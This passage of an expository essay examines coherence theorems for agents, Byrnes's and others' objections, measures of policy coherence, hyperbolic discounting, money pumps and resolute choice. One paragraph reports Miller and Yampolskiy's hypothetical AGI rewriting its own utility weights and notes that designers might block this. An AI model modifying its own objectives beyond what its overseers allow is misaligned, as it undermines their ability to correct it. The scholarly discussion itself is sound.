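Wentworth and Lorell say that the result extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. If a policy always gets within ε of the best achievable utility and chooses inconsistently between two final states, the utilities of those states differ by at most ε. In the three-room house, the utilities of any two rooms then differ by at most ε. The restriction is looser across a long chain of links, since the two ends of a ten-link chain could differ by 10ε.

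They also stress that the theorem concerns revealed preferences, which we infer from what the agent would choose. Grace instead judges coherence by the preferences an agent actually has. We can apply the theorem without knowing how the agent works inside, but we need to know what it would choose in every state, which is far more than anyone learns by watching it for a while.

### Rewards along the way

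The theorem depends on there being no rewards before the end. Suppose we may attach any reward to any step. Take any value function V, however incoherent, and let the reward for moving from s to s′ at time t be

r = Vₜ(s) − Vₜ₊₁(s′)

If the reward for each move is r = Vₜ(s) − Vₜ₊₁(s′), then r + Vₜ₊₁(s′) = Vₜ(s) for every available action, so the Bellman equation holds everywhere. Wentworth describes a construction of this kind to a reader who asked why the near future should differ from the far future. In the number game, it makes even the corrupted entry correct. Moving from 23 to 22 now earns 76 − 90 = −14, and moving from 22 to 24 on the last turn earns 90 − 24 = 66.

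These rewards make the values fit by making the agent indifferent between all its available actions. Along every history, the rewards plus the final utility add up to V₀ of the starting state. To make a particular policy the only optimal one, we can subtract 1 from the reward of every action the policy doesn't take. The values stay the same, and each of those actions is now worth 1 less than the one the policy takes. So any policy is optimal for some rewards, just as any policy is optimal for some utility function over histories.

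For this reason Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence has interesting consequences only for agents that optimise things far away in time. They draw an analogy with electric fields. A physicist who may put charges anywhere can produce any field, just as an observer who may put rewards on every step can explain even the behaviour of a rock. In a vacuum, with the charges somewhere else, only certain fields are possible, and we can recognise them without knowing where the charges are.

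Distance in time doesn't seem to be quite the right dividing line, though. Suppose a reward may depend on the date and on the room the agent is in, but not on what it does there. We can still make any stored values fit by setting the reward for being in room s at time t to Vₜ(s) minus the highest Vₜ₊₁(s′) among the rooms s′ the agent can reach next. But we can't make every policy fit. An agent that always stays put must still find every room equally good at every later time step, even if it receives rewards throughout. The cookie cycle also remains impossible, because it involves only the values at time 2, regardless of which rewards produce them. To make every policy fit, we need rewards that depend on what the agent does in each room.

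Rewards can also be rare. In reply to a commenter, Wentworth says the theorem extends to an agent that cares about the state at one intermediate date as well as at the end, as long as there is plenty of "empty space", meaning steps with no reward. In the concert example, the days before the concert are empty space, and the equations constrain what the fan does with the ticket on those days.

### Routes that never meet

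A policy can be inconsistent only if the agent can face the same options from two different positions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that there may be no such positions. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and no state can be reached by two routes, so that the possible histories branch like a tree. We can then give the highest utility to the final state that the policy reaches from the start, and rank the end points of each untaken branch in the same way. Any policy is optimal under a utility function built like this, so every policy passes the test. Wentworth accepts this as technically correct.

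Any world becomes a tree if the state records everything that has happened. Another commenter illustrates this with a building that has a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, A and B, which can both be reached from either door. Suppose a visitor goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If only the final room counts, the rooms must be equally good for both choices to be optimal. But suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 8, and the visitor gets 3 extra for walking straight ahead, which leads from the front door to A and from the side door to B. Then A is worth 13 and B is worth 8 from the front door, while A is worth 10 and B is worth 11 from the side door. Both choices are now optimal, because the final state includes the door the visitor used as well as the room.

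So the theorem, like the reward hypothesis, has content only if we decide in advance what the states record.

Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the state of the world at a future time from preferences about the whole course of events. Byrnes notes that under the known laws of physics, the exact state of the world preserves its entire past, so a wish never to use one's little finger could count as a wish about the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes regards this as an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many histories lead to the same end point. For example, someone who cares only about what a ledger of past deeds shows in 2050 could behave as they like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody could ever tamper with the ledger, Byrnes would call that person's preference one about the whole course of events, with the ledger as a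 way of implementing it.

Wentworth adds that no real agent could see the positions of all those molecules, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state. Without this assumption the proof fails. Suppose two hikers at the same junction want to reach the same hut. One has passed a correct signpost and turns left, and the other has passed a vandalised one and turns right. They choose differently in the same state because they have different beliefs, so their choices don't show that they find the two destinations equally good.

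According to Wentworth and Lorell, chance in what happens next is easier to handle because the agent still knows its current state. When it doesn't, a value for each state no longer makes sense, and an observer has to infer the agent's beliefs and utilities from the same choices. New kinds of behaviour also become sensible, such as a hiker piling up stones at the junction to remember which way they went, which would be pointless for an agent that always sees the whole state. Almost every real agent is uncertain about its situation, so this is a more serious limit than the case of the tree.

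### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

Critics object that the theorem begs the question, because it assumes utilities over final states when the dispute was about whether capable agents must have utilities over outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence was always about whether a system maximises utility over some specific things, rather than over anything at all, and that we have to name these things before we can apply the test.

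This reply preserves the theorem but limits its use. An agent that cares only about distant outcomes must make choices that fit together along the way, but it doesn't follow that an agent does or should care only about distant outcomes. Byrnes proposes starting the argument about dangerous AI with the claim that systems acting on preferences about the distant future are frightening, then discussing whether anyone is likely to build them. One commenter answers that even such preferences need not amount to maximising the expected amount of any particular thing, so the argument would still need another premise.

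Byrnes also objects to treating long-range planners and rocks as the only options. Commenting on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, he describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour and integrity. People also care whether things are pleasant or unpleasant right now, and their stored values rest on an incomplete picture of the world. For any of these reasons, a person might fail Wentworth's test without having picked up a bad idea.

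If a test of coherence counts only the final state, Bob's refusal to cheat a customer looks like a mistake whenever cheating would clear the debt sooner. But if we allow any reward for any action, whatever he does counts as coherent. A middle course is to assume that every dishonest act carries the same penalty for Bob. Suppose he refuses to cheat for £500 on Monday but cheats for £50 on Tuesday, and a pound reduces the debt equally on both days. No fixed penalty fits both choices. So agents with standards of conduct can also be incoherent, provided that we limit how those standards may vary.

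### Measuring coherence in policies

The theorem classifies policies as either coherent or incoherent. But a policy for a large environment may contain thousands of choices, and a few bad ones should count less than a few hundred, so several researchers have tried to measure how coherent a policy is.

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, ask how many reward functions a policy is optimal for. One can pick a policy directly at random, or pick a reward function at random and then an optimal policy for it. They define

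coherence(π) = P(π, by way of a random reward function) / P(π, directly at random)

For example, suppose an agent in a house with two rooms, A and B, can stay or switch at every step. There are four policies, so choosing one directly at random gives each a probability of 0.25. Suppose instead that each of the four possible steps has a randomly drawn reward between −1 and 1, and that the agent is very patient. Going to room A and staying there is then best with a probability of about 0.35, and so is going to room B and staying there. Switching forever is best with a probability of about 0.29. Staying in whichever room the agent starts in is almost never best, because one room is almost always better to stay in than the other. Dividing these probabilities by 0.25 gives scores of about 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 0. The policy that failed the toy theorem comes last here too, even though this measure allows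 rewards on every step.

Counting reward functions isn't practical in larger environments, so Xu, Ngo and Soto train a classifier to predict whether a policy was picked at random or came from a reward function. If the classifier is given equal numbers of both kinds and assigns a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's coherence is p/(1 − p). They generated 10,000 MDPs with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay in its current state. The most informative feature was the number of states in which the policy stayed put. Policies that did so often were more likely to be random, and policies that led to states with more exits were more likely to come from reward functions.

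This classifier separates policies that are good for some reward function from random policies. Wentworth's test is closer to comparing policies for rewards on a few steps with policies for rewards on every step. The classifier failed on that comparison, and Xu, Ngo and Soto found that the two kinds of policy were too alike in such small environments. The results also depend on the structure of the environment. When the probabilities of the next state were random, the optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions were nearly all different, which made them hard to tell from random policies.

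A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), uses a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. The classifier learned to distinguish 50 policies trained with rewards only in final states from 50 trained with rewards on every step. It also gave lower scores to good taxi policies after the experimenters altered 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, as a measure of coherence should. But when agents trained for more than about 10,000 episodes on the normal taxi rewards, their scores began to fall. More practice at one task should hardly make an agent less coherent, so the classifier was probably responding in part to length of training, since its own examples had trained for 1,000 episodes.

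Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tested the idea by training copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems. They corrected either every token (a word or piece of a word) or only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could rank these copies correctly, even on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse correction has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity. It is weaker evidence about coherence, since correcting one random token is not much like giving a model a distant end.

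Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, measure whether an agent's current choices take account of its later ones, which is closer to the Bellman equation. In their example, a runner in a mountain race can take a ridge path or a forest path. The ridge path forks, and one branch leads quickly to the finish while the other ends in a chasm. The forest path also forks, and both branches reach the finish, but so slowly that the runner succeeds only three times in four.

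Suppose we build a policy by imagining runners who choose every turn at random and copying those who succeed. Random runners succeed half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, so the policy takes the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 40%. But at the fork on the ridge, the policy always picks the safe branch, because no random runner who fell into the chasm succeeded. The policy therefore always succeeds on the ridge, yet it takes the ridge less often than the forest because half the random runners on the ridge fell.

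Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence as the distance between a policy and the one implied by its own future success. If the copy should choose each path in proportion to its chance of success, it should take the ridge with probability 1/(1 + 0.75), or 57%. A runner who does this is perfectly coherent by their definition but not optimal, since the best policy is to take the ridge every time. The standard for coherence can be lax because it depends on how strongly we decide future success should influence the present decision.

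Repeating the copying step with the runner's own attempts raises the probability of the ridge from 40% to 47%, then to 54%, and eventually towards 100%. Karwowski and Douglas prove that such retraining never lowers the expected return, and that incoherence vanishes in the limit. They also ran four rounds of retraining in 140 small random MDPs. The correlation between return and coherence within each MDP averaged 0.978, which is partly expected because the proofs imply that repeated retraining tends to improve both. When they pooled all the MDPs, the correlation was still 0.863.

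Their measure requires the rewards as an input, so we can use it to check whether an agent pursues a known end consistently. Unlike Wentworth's test, it can't be applied to an agent whose ends we don't know. The AI company Anthropic uses "incoherence" in another sense, to mean unpredictable failures that serve no consistent objective.

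## Which changes of preference over time expose an agent to loss?

Wentworth's tests let a stored value change from one date to the next, as the value of a train ticket should. But some changes lead to loss. Someone who pays for a year at the gym in January and stops going in February has wasted money, and may have done the same the year before. To tell these changes from harmless ones, we need to know why an agent might rank two options differently tomorrow than today. Its situation may have changed, it may have learned something, or it may have come to want different ends.

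### Changes that fit one fixed ranking

A utility function that takes histories as inputs doesn't have to change when the agent's situation does. For example, at eight, after dinner, a diner would rather rest than eat again, but still ranks the evenings that remain possible the same way as at six.

News changes the probability of each history but not its utility. The concert fan's ticket was worth 6 without the offer of a lift and 1 with it. Suppose that on Monday the fan thinks there is a 40% chance that the friend will offer a lift on Tuesday. With a ticket, the fan's prospects are worth 9 either way. Without one, they are worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5, so on Monday the ticket is worth 4. A fan who buys it for 4 and then hears about the lift will sell it for anything above 1. The resulting loss is bad luck, and 4 was still a fair price, because a 60% chance of gaining 2 balances a 40% chance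 of losing 3.

An agent's ends have changed if it reverses its ranking of two histories that are both still possible, and no news explains the reversal. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, formalize this test for a consumer who spreads spending over three periods. They hold first-period consumption fixed and compare two rankings of the possible amounts for the other two periods, one made before the first period ends and one made after. If the rankings differ, the consumer's tastes have changed. Both rankings can take first-period consumption into account, so losing one's appetite after dinner doesn't count as a change of taste.

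### Predicted wants

The commenter on Tyre's essay proposed that if you can predict you will want something, you should want it now. This rule makes sense if the thing wanted includes a date. Someone who has just had lunch and will want dinner at seven need not want to eat now, but should already want to have dinner at seven and be willing to book a table.

Let X be a dated prospect of this kind. If the agent receives no reward between today and tomorrow, the rule is

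V_today(X) = E[ V_tomorrow(X) ]

where E is the average over what the agent might learn by tomorrow, weighted by today's probabilities. The fan's ticket obeys it, because 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. Rewards in between and discounting enter as they do in the Bellman equation. An agent with a fixed utility function over histories always obeys the rule if it updates its beliefs correctly, because today's expectation is the average of the expectations it might have tomorrow.

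Suppose an agent values the delivery of a vase next week at 5 today, and will predictably value the same delivery at 3 tomorrow without having learned anything. A trader can sell the agent the delivery for 4.90 today and buy it back for 3.10 tomorrow, leaving the agent with no vase and 1.80 poorer. A predictable rise is just as costly, since an agent that owns the delivery and values it at 3 today and 5 tomorrow will sell it for 3.10 today and buy it back for 4.90 tomorrow.

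The rule also clarifies Grace's example of an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. If these are prices for one day's use of the ball, the agent may simply enjoy having it more on Tuesdays. If they are prices for keeping it permanently, a trader can buy the ball from the agent for just over 10 blue balls on Monday and sell it back for just under 15 on Tuesday.

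An agent can obey the rule even when its ends change. If the vase is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7 to the agent tomorrow, the average is 5, whether the agent is waiting for news about the vase or has unpredictable moods. No trader can count on a profit in either case. Yet by today's standards, selling the vase for 3.10 is sensible if bad news lowered its value to the agent, and wasteful if a bad mood did.

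The rule also doesn't determine whether today's values should change to match tomorrow's or the reverse. The commenter offers two arguments for the rule. First, an agent that foresees a change it disagrees with will usually want to modify itself to prevent the change. Second, an agent that goes through the change anyway will look back on its earlier resistance as a mistake and learn to agree with such changes in advance. The first argument implies that the agent should keep valuing the vase at 5, while the second implies that it should lower the value to 3 today. The first seems more sensible for a non-smoker who foresees becoming addicted, since it would be odd to start wanting next year's cigarettes now.

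### Rewards that matter more when they are close

People often resolve to start saving next month, then put it off another month when the time comes. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best spending plan today will keep to it if everything turns out as expected. In general they won't, because the weight they give each future pleasure depends on how far away it is.

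Weights that depend on the calendar date do not cause this problem. In Strotz's example, someone looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. If they give the date a particular weight because it is their birthday, that weight stays the same as the date approaches, but if they give it little weight because it is far away, the weight grows. An agent that weights dates by how far away they are can apply the same formula every day and still rank the same histories differently, because the formula measures distance from the present day.

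*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an agent that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), a simple case of hyperbolic discounting. On Tuesday the agent will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. This is time-inconsistency, in which an agent prefers a plan but can foresee that it will later prefer to abandon it, without having learned anything new.

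The reversal happens because the agent needs a larger reward to wait the extra day on Tuesday than it did on Monday. On Monday, the later reward has to be 1.5 times as large as the earlier one. On Tuesday, it has to be twice as large, and 30 is only 1.875 times 16.

Under exponential discounting, a reward t days away has a weight of γᵗ, so each extra day of delay reduces its weight by the same proportion. When a day passes, the weights of all future rewards grow by the same factor, 1/γ, so their ranking stays the same. With γ = 0.6, the later reward is worth more than the earlier one both on Monday (10.8 against 9.6) and on Tuesday (18 against 16). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites proofs that only exponential discounting always preserves rankings in this way, if the agent measures delays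 from the current date and uses the same weights at every date. An agent can be very impatient and still be consistent. With a γ of 0.1, it cares very little about next week, but it never reverses its plans. Ericson and Laibson point out that people, too, can give priority to the present without being inconsistent or wanting to restrict their future choices.

### Ignoring the change, planning around it or binding oneself

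Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, then exercise, for −16, and then enjoy the benefits, for 30. At any point before exercising, it can go home, for 0. It discounts rewards with the same hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

Before buying the membership, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan is better than going home. After buying it, the agent values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The part of the plan that follows the purchase is worth 2 on the first day and −1 on the second. No positive discount factor can turn 2 into −1, so the rule about predicted wants fails here even if we allow for discounting.

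| Agent | What it does | Total by the first day's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: ignores the coming change | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated: plans around the change | Goes home without buying | 0 |
| Resolute: keeps to the first day's plan | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |

The naive agent follows a dominated strategy, since it pays for a membership and gets nothing in return. The sophisticated agent avoids this loss but misses the plan that looked best on the first day, so it would pay up to 1 on that day to bind itself to exercise. Strotz calls this precommitment, and his epigraph is the passage from the *Odyssey* in which the hero asks his crew to tie him up. The agent can also bind itself with a penalty. If it signs a contract to pay 2 for skipping the gym, then on the second day exercising (−1) beats going home (−2), and it never has to pay.

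Strotz wondered why people don't bind themselves more often, and suggested uncertainty as the reason. Suppose the agent might injure itself after signing and be unable to exercise. It would then pay 1 for the membership and 2 for the penalty a day later, a total of −2 by the first day's weights. Signing is worth 1 if there is no injury, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of injury is below one in three. The option value in the earlier ticket examples is here a reason not to commit.

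A resolute agent can keep to its plan without a contract to bind it. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates the appeal of this with a person who plans to watch one episode of a programme during a coffee break and then wants another. The paper notes that she seems to do better by her own standards if she resists without any burdensome commitment.

Skalse and Abate find that an agent that sticks to its original ends may need a more complex policy than one that doesn't. In any problem that is sure to end within a fixed number of steps, some naive policy and some sophisticated policy depend only on the current state, so an agent's policy can stay the same even while its ranking of histories keeps changing. A resolute policy may also have to depend on the date, because the agent has to remember how it weighted things at the start.

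Naive agents can also learn to be sophisticated. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies agents that must decide when to stop, such as a gambler choosing when to leave a casino. After each round the agent sees what it actually did, and in the next round it assumes that its later selves will do the same. Its last decision is right from the start, and each round corrects at least one more of the decisions before it. With T periods, the agent becomes sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds. In the gym example, one round is enough.

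Distorting probabilities, like discounting, can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Because Hu and Zhou's gambler distorts probabilities, they plan to leave when losing and continue when winning, but do the opposite at the table.

### How much can a trader gain?

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, constructs a money pump for a naive consumer, called Naif, who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. On any day, Naif gives that day's utility a weight of 1 and each later day's utility a weight of 1/2. The utility of consuming an amount is its logarithm, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

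| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

On day 1, Naif weights days 2 and 3 equally, so he accepts slightly less in total in exchange for a more even split between them. On day 2, Naif weights that day twice as heavily as day 3, so he gives up some of day 3's consumption to get more immediately. Naif finds each trade acceptable, but ends up with less on every day than at the start. A sophisticated consumer would foresee the second trade and refuse the first.

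The trader can do this only because Naif has nobody else to trade with. When traders compete, they have to offer better prices, and Naif goes from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and back to (3, 2, 1). Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market, consumers of a broad class, including inconsistent ones, never make a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), adds that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only against people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

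Even so, competition and foresight don't prevent every loss. In Laibson's example, a sophisticated consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and can trade one unit for one unit between any two days. On day 1 the consumer knows that tomorrow they will trade until day 2 has twice as much as day 3. Their best response is to take 3 units now, which leaves 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. Although the consumer makes the best available choice every day, the result is worse than the original amounts by each day's own weights, so on every day they would have preferred a closed market.

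An observer might never notice the inconsistency. At any fixed market prices, Naif spends half the budget on day 1, a third on day 2 and a sixth on day 3. So would someone with unchanging tastes and the utility function 3 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃, where cₜ is consumption on day t. Selden and Wei call consumers like Naif effectively consistent, and find other utility functions for which this holds. They say that a consumer whose tastes change is generally open to a money pump, but that market trades can't impoverish an effectively consistent one. Naif loses only because a single trader can make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

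### Two consistent goals, one inconsistent agent

An agent can be inconsistent even if it discounts every goal exponentially. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two totals gives the following values.

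| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the same table applies tomorrow, so the agent plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the agent is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good for each goal. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. To be consistent, the agent must also discount the sum at a single rate from each day to the next. It can't do this if one part of the sum shrinks by half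 each day and the other by a tenth.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per goal, rather than its whole history, but the same day of play is now worth less than it was the day before.

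This makes the agent consistent by letting its first-day preferences govern all later choices. After twenty days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original level, even if the agent has come to enjoy an occasional day off. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of past weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value playing every tenth day. If the old weights fade by 2% a step, it plays once, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day. By its first-day preferences, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing once and working for ever. Giving up strict consistency loses almost nothing by that measure here, because the first-day preferences give very little weight to such distant days.

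### Irrational or only costly?

Time-inconsistent preferences can be complete and transitive at every date. As Miller and Yampolskiy point out, they therefore don't violate economists' usual definition of rationality. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a properly forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being in all future periods, and that this makes their preferences time-inconsistent.

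Suppose today's well-being is today's pleasure, plus 0.4 times tomorrow's well-being, plus 0.2 times the well-being of the day after. Tomorrow's pleasure then has a weight of 0.4. Pleasure the day after counts both directly and through tomorrow's well-being, so its weight is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. Today the pleasures of those two days matter almost equally, but tomorrow their weights will be 1 and 0.4. It would be strange to call someone irrational for caring directly about their well-being the day after tomorrow.

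The naive gym-goer is easier to criticise than the sophisticated agent, because an unused membership is a waste by the gym-goer's preferences on both days. When the sophisticated agent goes home, it gives up something only by its preferences on the first day. Calling this a loss to the agent assumes that the first day's preferences take priority.

Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", whose utilities are as hard to compare as those of different people. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* applies a similar idea to choices that may change what one values. While deciding whether to adopt a child, Pettigrew came to think that a person facing such a choice should choose as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values.

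In the gym example, exercising is worth 1 to the self who buys the membership, −1 to the self who has to exercise, and 30 to the self who enjoys the benefits. If we can compare these numbers and weight the selves equally, exercising is clearly better. This result depends on counting the third self, to whom the second self gives only half weight, and on comparing value between selves, which Strotz found very doubtful.

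A common reply is that a capable agent would modify itself to remove this conflict. Miller and Yampolskiy show how a hypothetical AI with general intelligence could do this by replacing its weights with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the modification. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday the 16 has a weight of 1/2 and the 30 has a weight of 1/3. Waiting is still worth more, 10 compared with 8, so the agent keeps to its plan. The new weights are tied to fixed dates, like the birthday in Strotz's example.

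Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an agent might not do this. Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function, it may dislike such changes for their own sake, or it may find another way to bind its later self easier. If it does modify itself, the result depends on when it gets the chance. An agent that fixes its weights on Monday will wait for the 30, but one that first gets the chance on Tuesday will fix the weights that favour taking the 16. Either way it becomes consistent only because the self that acted first imposed its ranking on the others.

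## What changes when whole policies are compared?

The resolute gym-goer exercises on the second day because exercising was part of the plan that looked best on the first day, even though going home looks better by then. An agent can choose this way, comparing whole policies in advance and carrying out the best one, or it can judge each act by its value when the time comes.

Usually both methods lead to the same behaviour. If the agent's ends don't change, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, backward induction finds a policy that is best from the start and stays best from every state the agent reaches. The concert fan who picks the best plan on day 1 has no reason to abandon it on day 2. But the methods can lead to different behaviour when someone else responds to the agent's policy, when the agent's preferences violate independence, or when the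 agent can't rank all its options.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker stuck in the desert. The only passing driver wants 1,000 for a lift to town, but the hitchhiker can't pay until they reach town. The driver is good at reading people and gives lifts only to those who will pay. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and paying costs 1,000.

Once in town, the hitchhiker already has the 1,000,000, and paying would reduce it to 999,000. So someone who judges each act when the time comes will not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves this person in the desert with nothing. Someone whose policy is to pay gets the lift and ends up with 999,000.

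The driver does not have to be a perfect judge. If the driver is right with probability p, a person who would pay can expect p × 999,000, and a person who would not can expect (1 − p) × 1,000,000.

| Chance that the driver is right | Policy of paying | Policy of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 999,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 899,100 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 499,500 | 500,000 |

Paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

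Backward induction fails here because it assumes that the chance of reaching town doesn't depend on what the hitchhiker would do there. It picks the best act in town, keeping the money, and that choice makes the town unreachable. A contract with a penalty of more than 1,000 would solve the problem, as a contract did for the gym-goer, because paying would then be the best act in town. Without a contract, it is controversial whether paying is rational. One view is that the hitchhiker would be wise to become the kind of person who pays, but paying is still a mistake.

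David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reject this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), they think a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns, even when this means not choosing the act that serves them best. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The money arrives before the time for drinking and depends only on the intention, but it is hard to intend to do something you expect to refuse. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that someone who did well to adopt the plan should drink the toxin, which some philosophers find completely counter-intuitive. Paying the driver seems more reasonable, but perhaps only because the driver has earned the money. If so, the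 hitchhiker cares about something besides rescue and money, which the numbers above don't include.

### Should the past affect a choice?

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, argues that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead. Hammond represents a decision problem as a tree that branches wherever the agent or chance settles something, with a consequence at the end of each path. The agent's choices must meet two conditions in every finite tree:

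- Consistency: at each branching point, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the agent's choices lead to the same lotteries in both.

These conditions imply independence. Suppose an agent takes A when it can have A or B. In one tree, the agent faces this choice with probability p, and otherwise gets Q. By consistency, it will choose A if it gets the chance. In a second tree, the agent chooses at the start between "A with probability p, otherwise Q" and "B with probability p, otherwise Q". Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so by consequentialism the agent must choose the lottery with A in the second tree too. Hammond shows that if the agent's choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

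Hammond considers the consistency condition almost tautological. When the agent reaches a branching point, it faces only the rest of the tree, so an earlier recommendation to do something else has no force. If a past resolution matters ethically, Hammond would include it, and whether the agent honoured it, in the consequences. For example, if breaking a promise to the driver is worse for the hitchhiker than losing 1,000, paying is the best act once the hitchhiker is in town. Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can add anything we like to the consequences, so it has content only once we have decided what counts as a consequence.

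Each chance event in Hammond's trees has a fixed probability, so they don't include the original hitchhiker problem, where the driver's decision depends on what the hitchhiker would do later.

The opposing case starts from people who violate independence, as in the Allais paradox. Suppose someone prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, but prefers a certain million to a gamble that gives five million ten times in eleven and otherwise nothing. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes how Howard Raiffa turned such preferences into a sequence of choices. The agent draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a fixed prize, here set at zero. If it is white, the agent chooses between the certain million and the gamble.

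Before the draw, the agent prefers planning to take the gamble, because this gives it a 10% chance of five million overall. After drawing a white ball, it prefers the certain million. This reversal can cost it money. If its original plan is to take the million, it will pay a small fee before the draw to switch to the gamble, and another small fee after a white ball to switch back. It then gets what the original plan would have given it, minus one fee, or two if the ball was white. A sophisticated agent foresees the second switch, so it doesn't pay for the first. In this problem, it acts like someone who maximises expected utility.

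In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) proposes a different solution. As Lotito explains, Machina thinks that a risk still matters after the agent has run it. After drawing a white ball, the agent should still compare the original lotteries, including the 89% chance of winning nothing, even though that risk has passed. It then prefers the gamble for the same reason as before, and so keeps to its plan. McClennen's resolute agent also keeps to its plan, because it treats its initial judgement as settling its later choices. Lotito regards the two proposals as substantially equivalent.

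Suppose an orange ball would have won a million. Then planning to take the million after a white ball would have guaranteed the agent a million, so on Machina's approach it would have preferred that plan and kept to it. This has the strange consequence that two people who have each drawn a white ball, and have the same options, should choose differently if an orange ball would have won them different amounts. That makes sense if they care about the risks they have run, like the parent who remembers tossing a fair coin for the sweet. But then Hammond could include those risks in the consequences. If they care only about money, it is hard to see why the orange balls should still matter.

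McClennen defends resoluteness partly because a resolute agent saves on contracts and penalties, and so can end up better off by both its earlier and its later standards. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez objects that allowing for resoluteness puts decision theory's role in assessing choices in conflict with its role in guiding them. In the gym example, we may judge that exercising completes the best plan, but an agent that now ranks going home higher needs some reason to act on our judgement instead of its own ranking.

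### An agent that can't rank its options

Plans matter even more for an agent with incomplete preferences. *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Kay, who might take a seven-day beach holiday with her children (A+), a six-day one (A), or a two-month painting course (B). She prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent between A and B, the extra day at the beach would make her prefer A+ to B.

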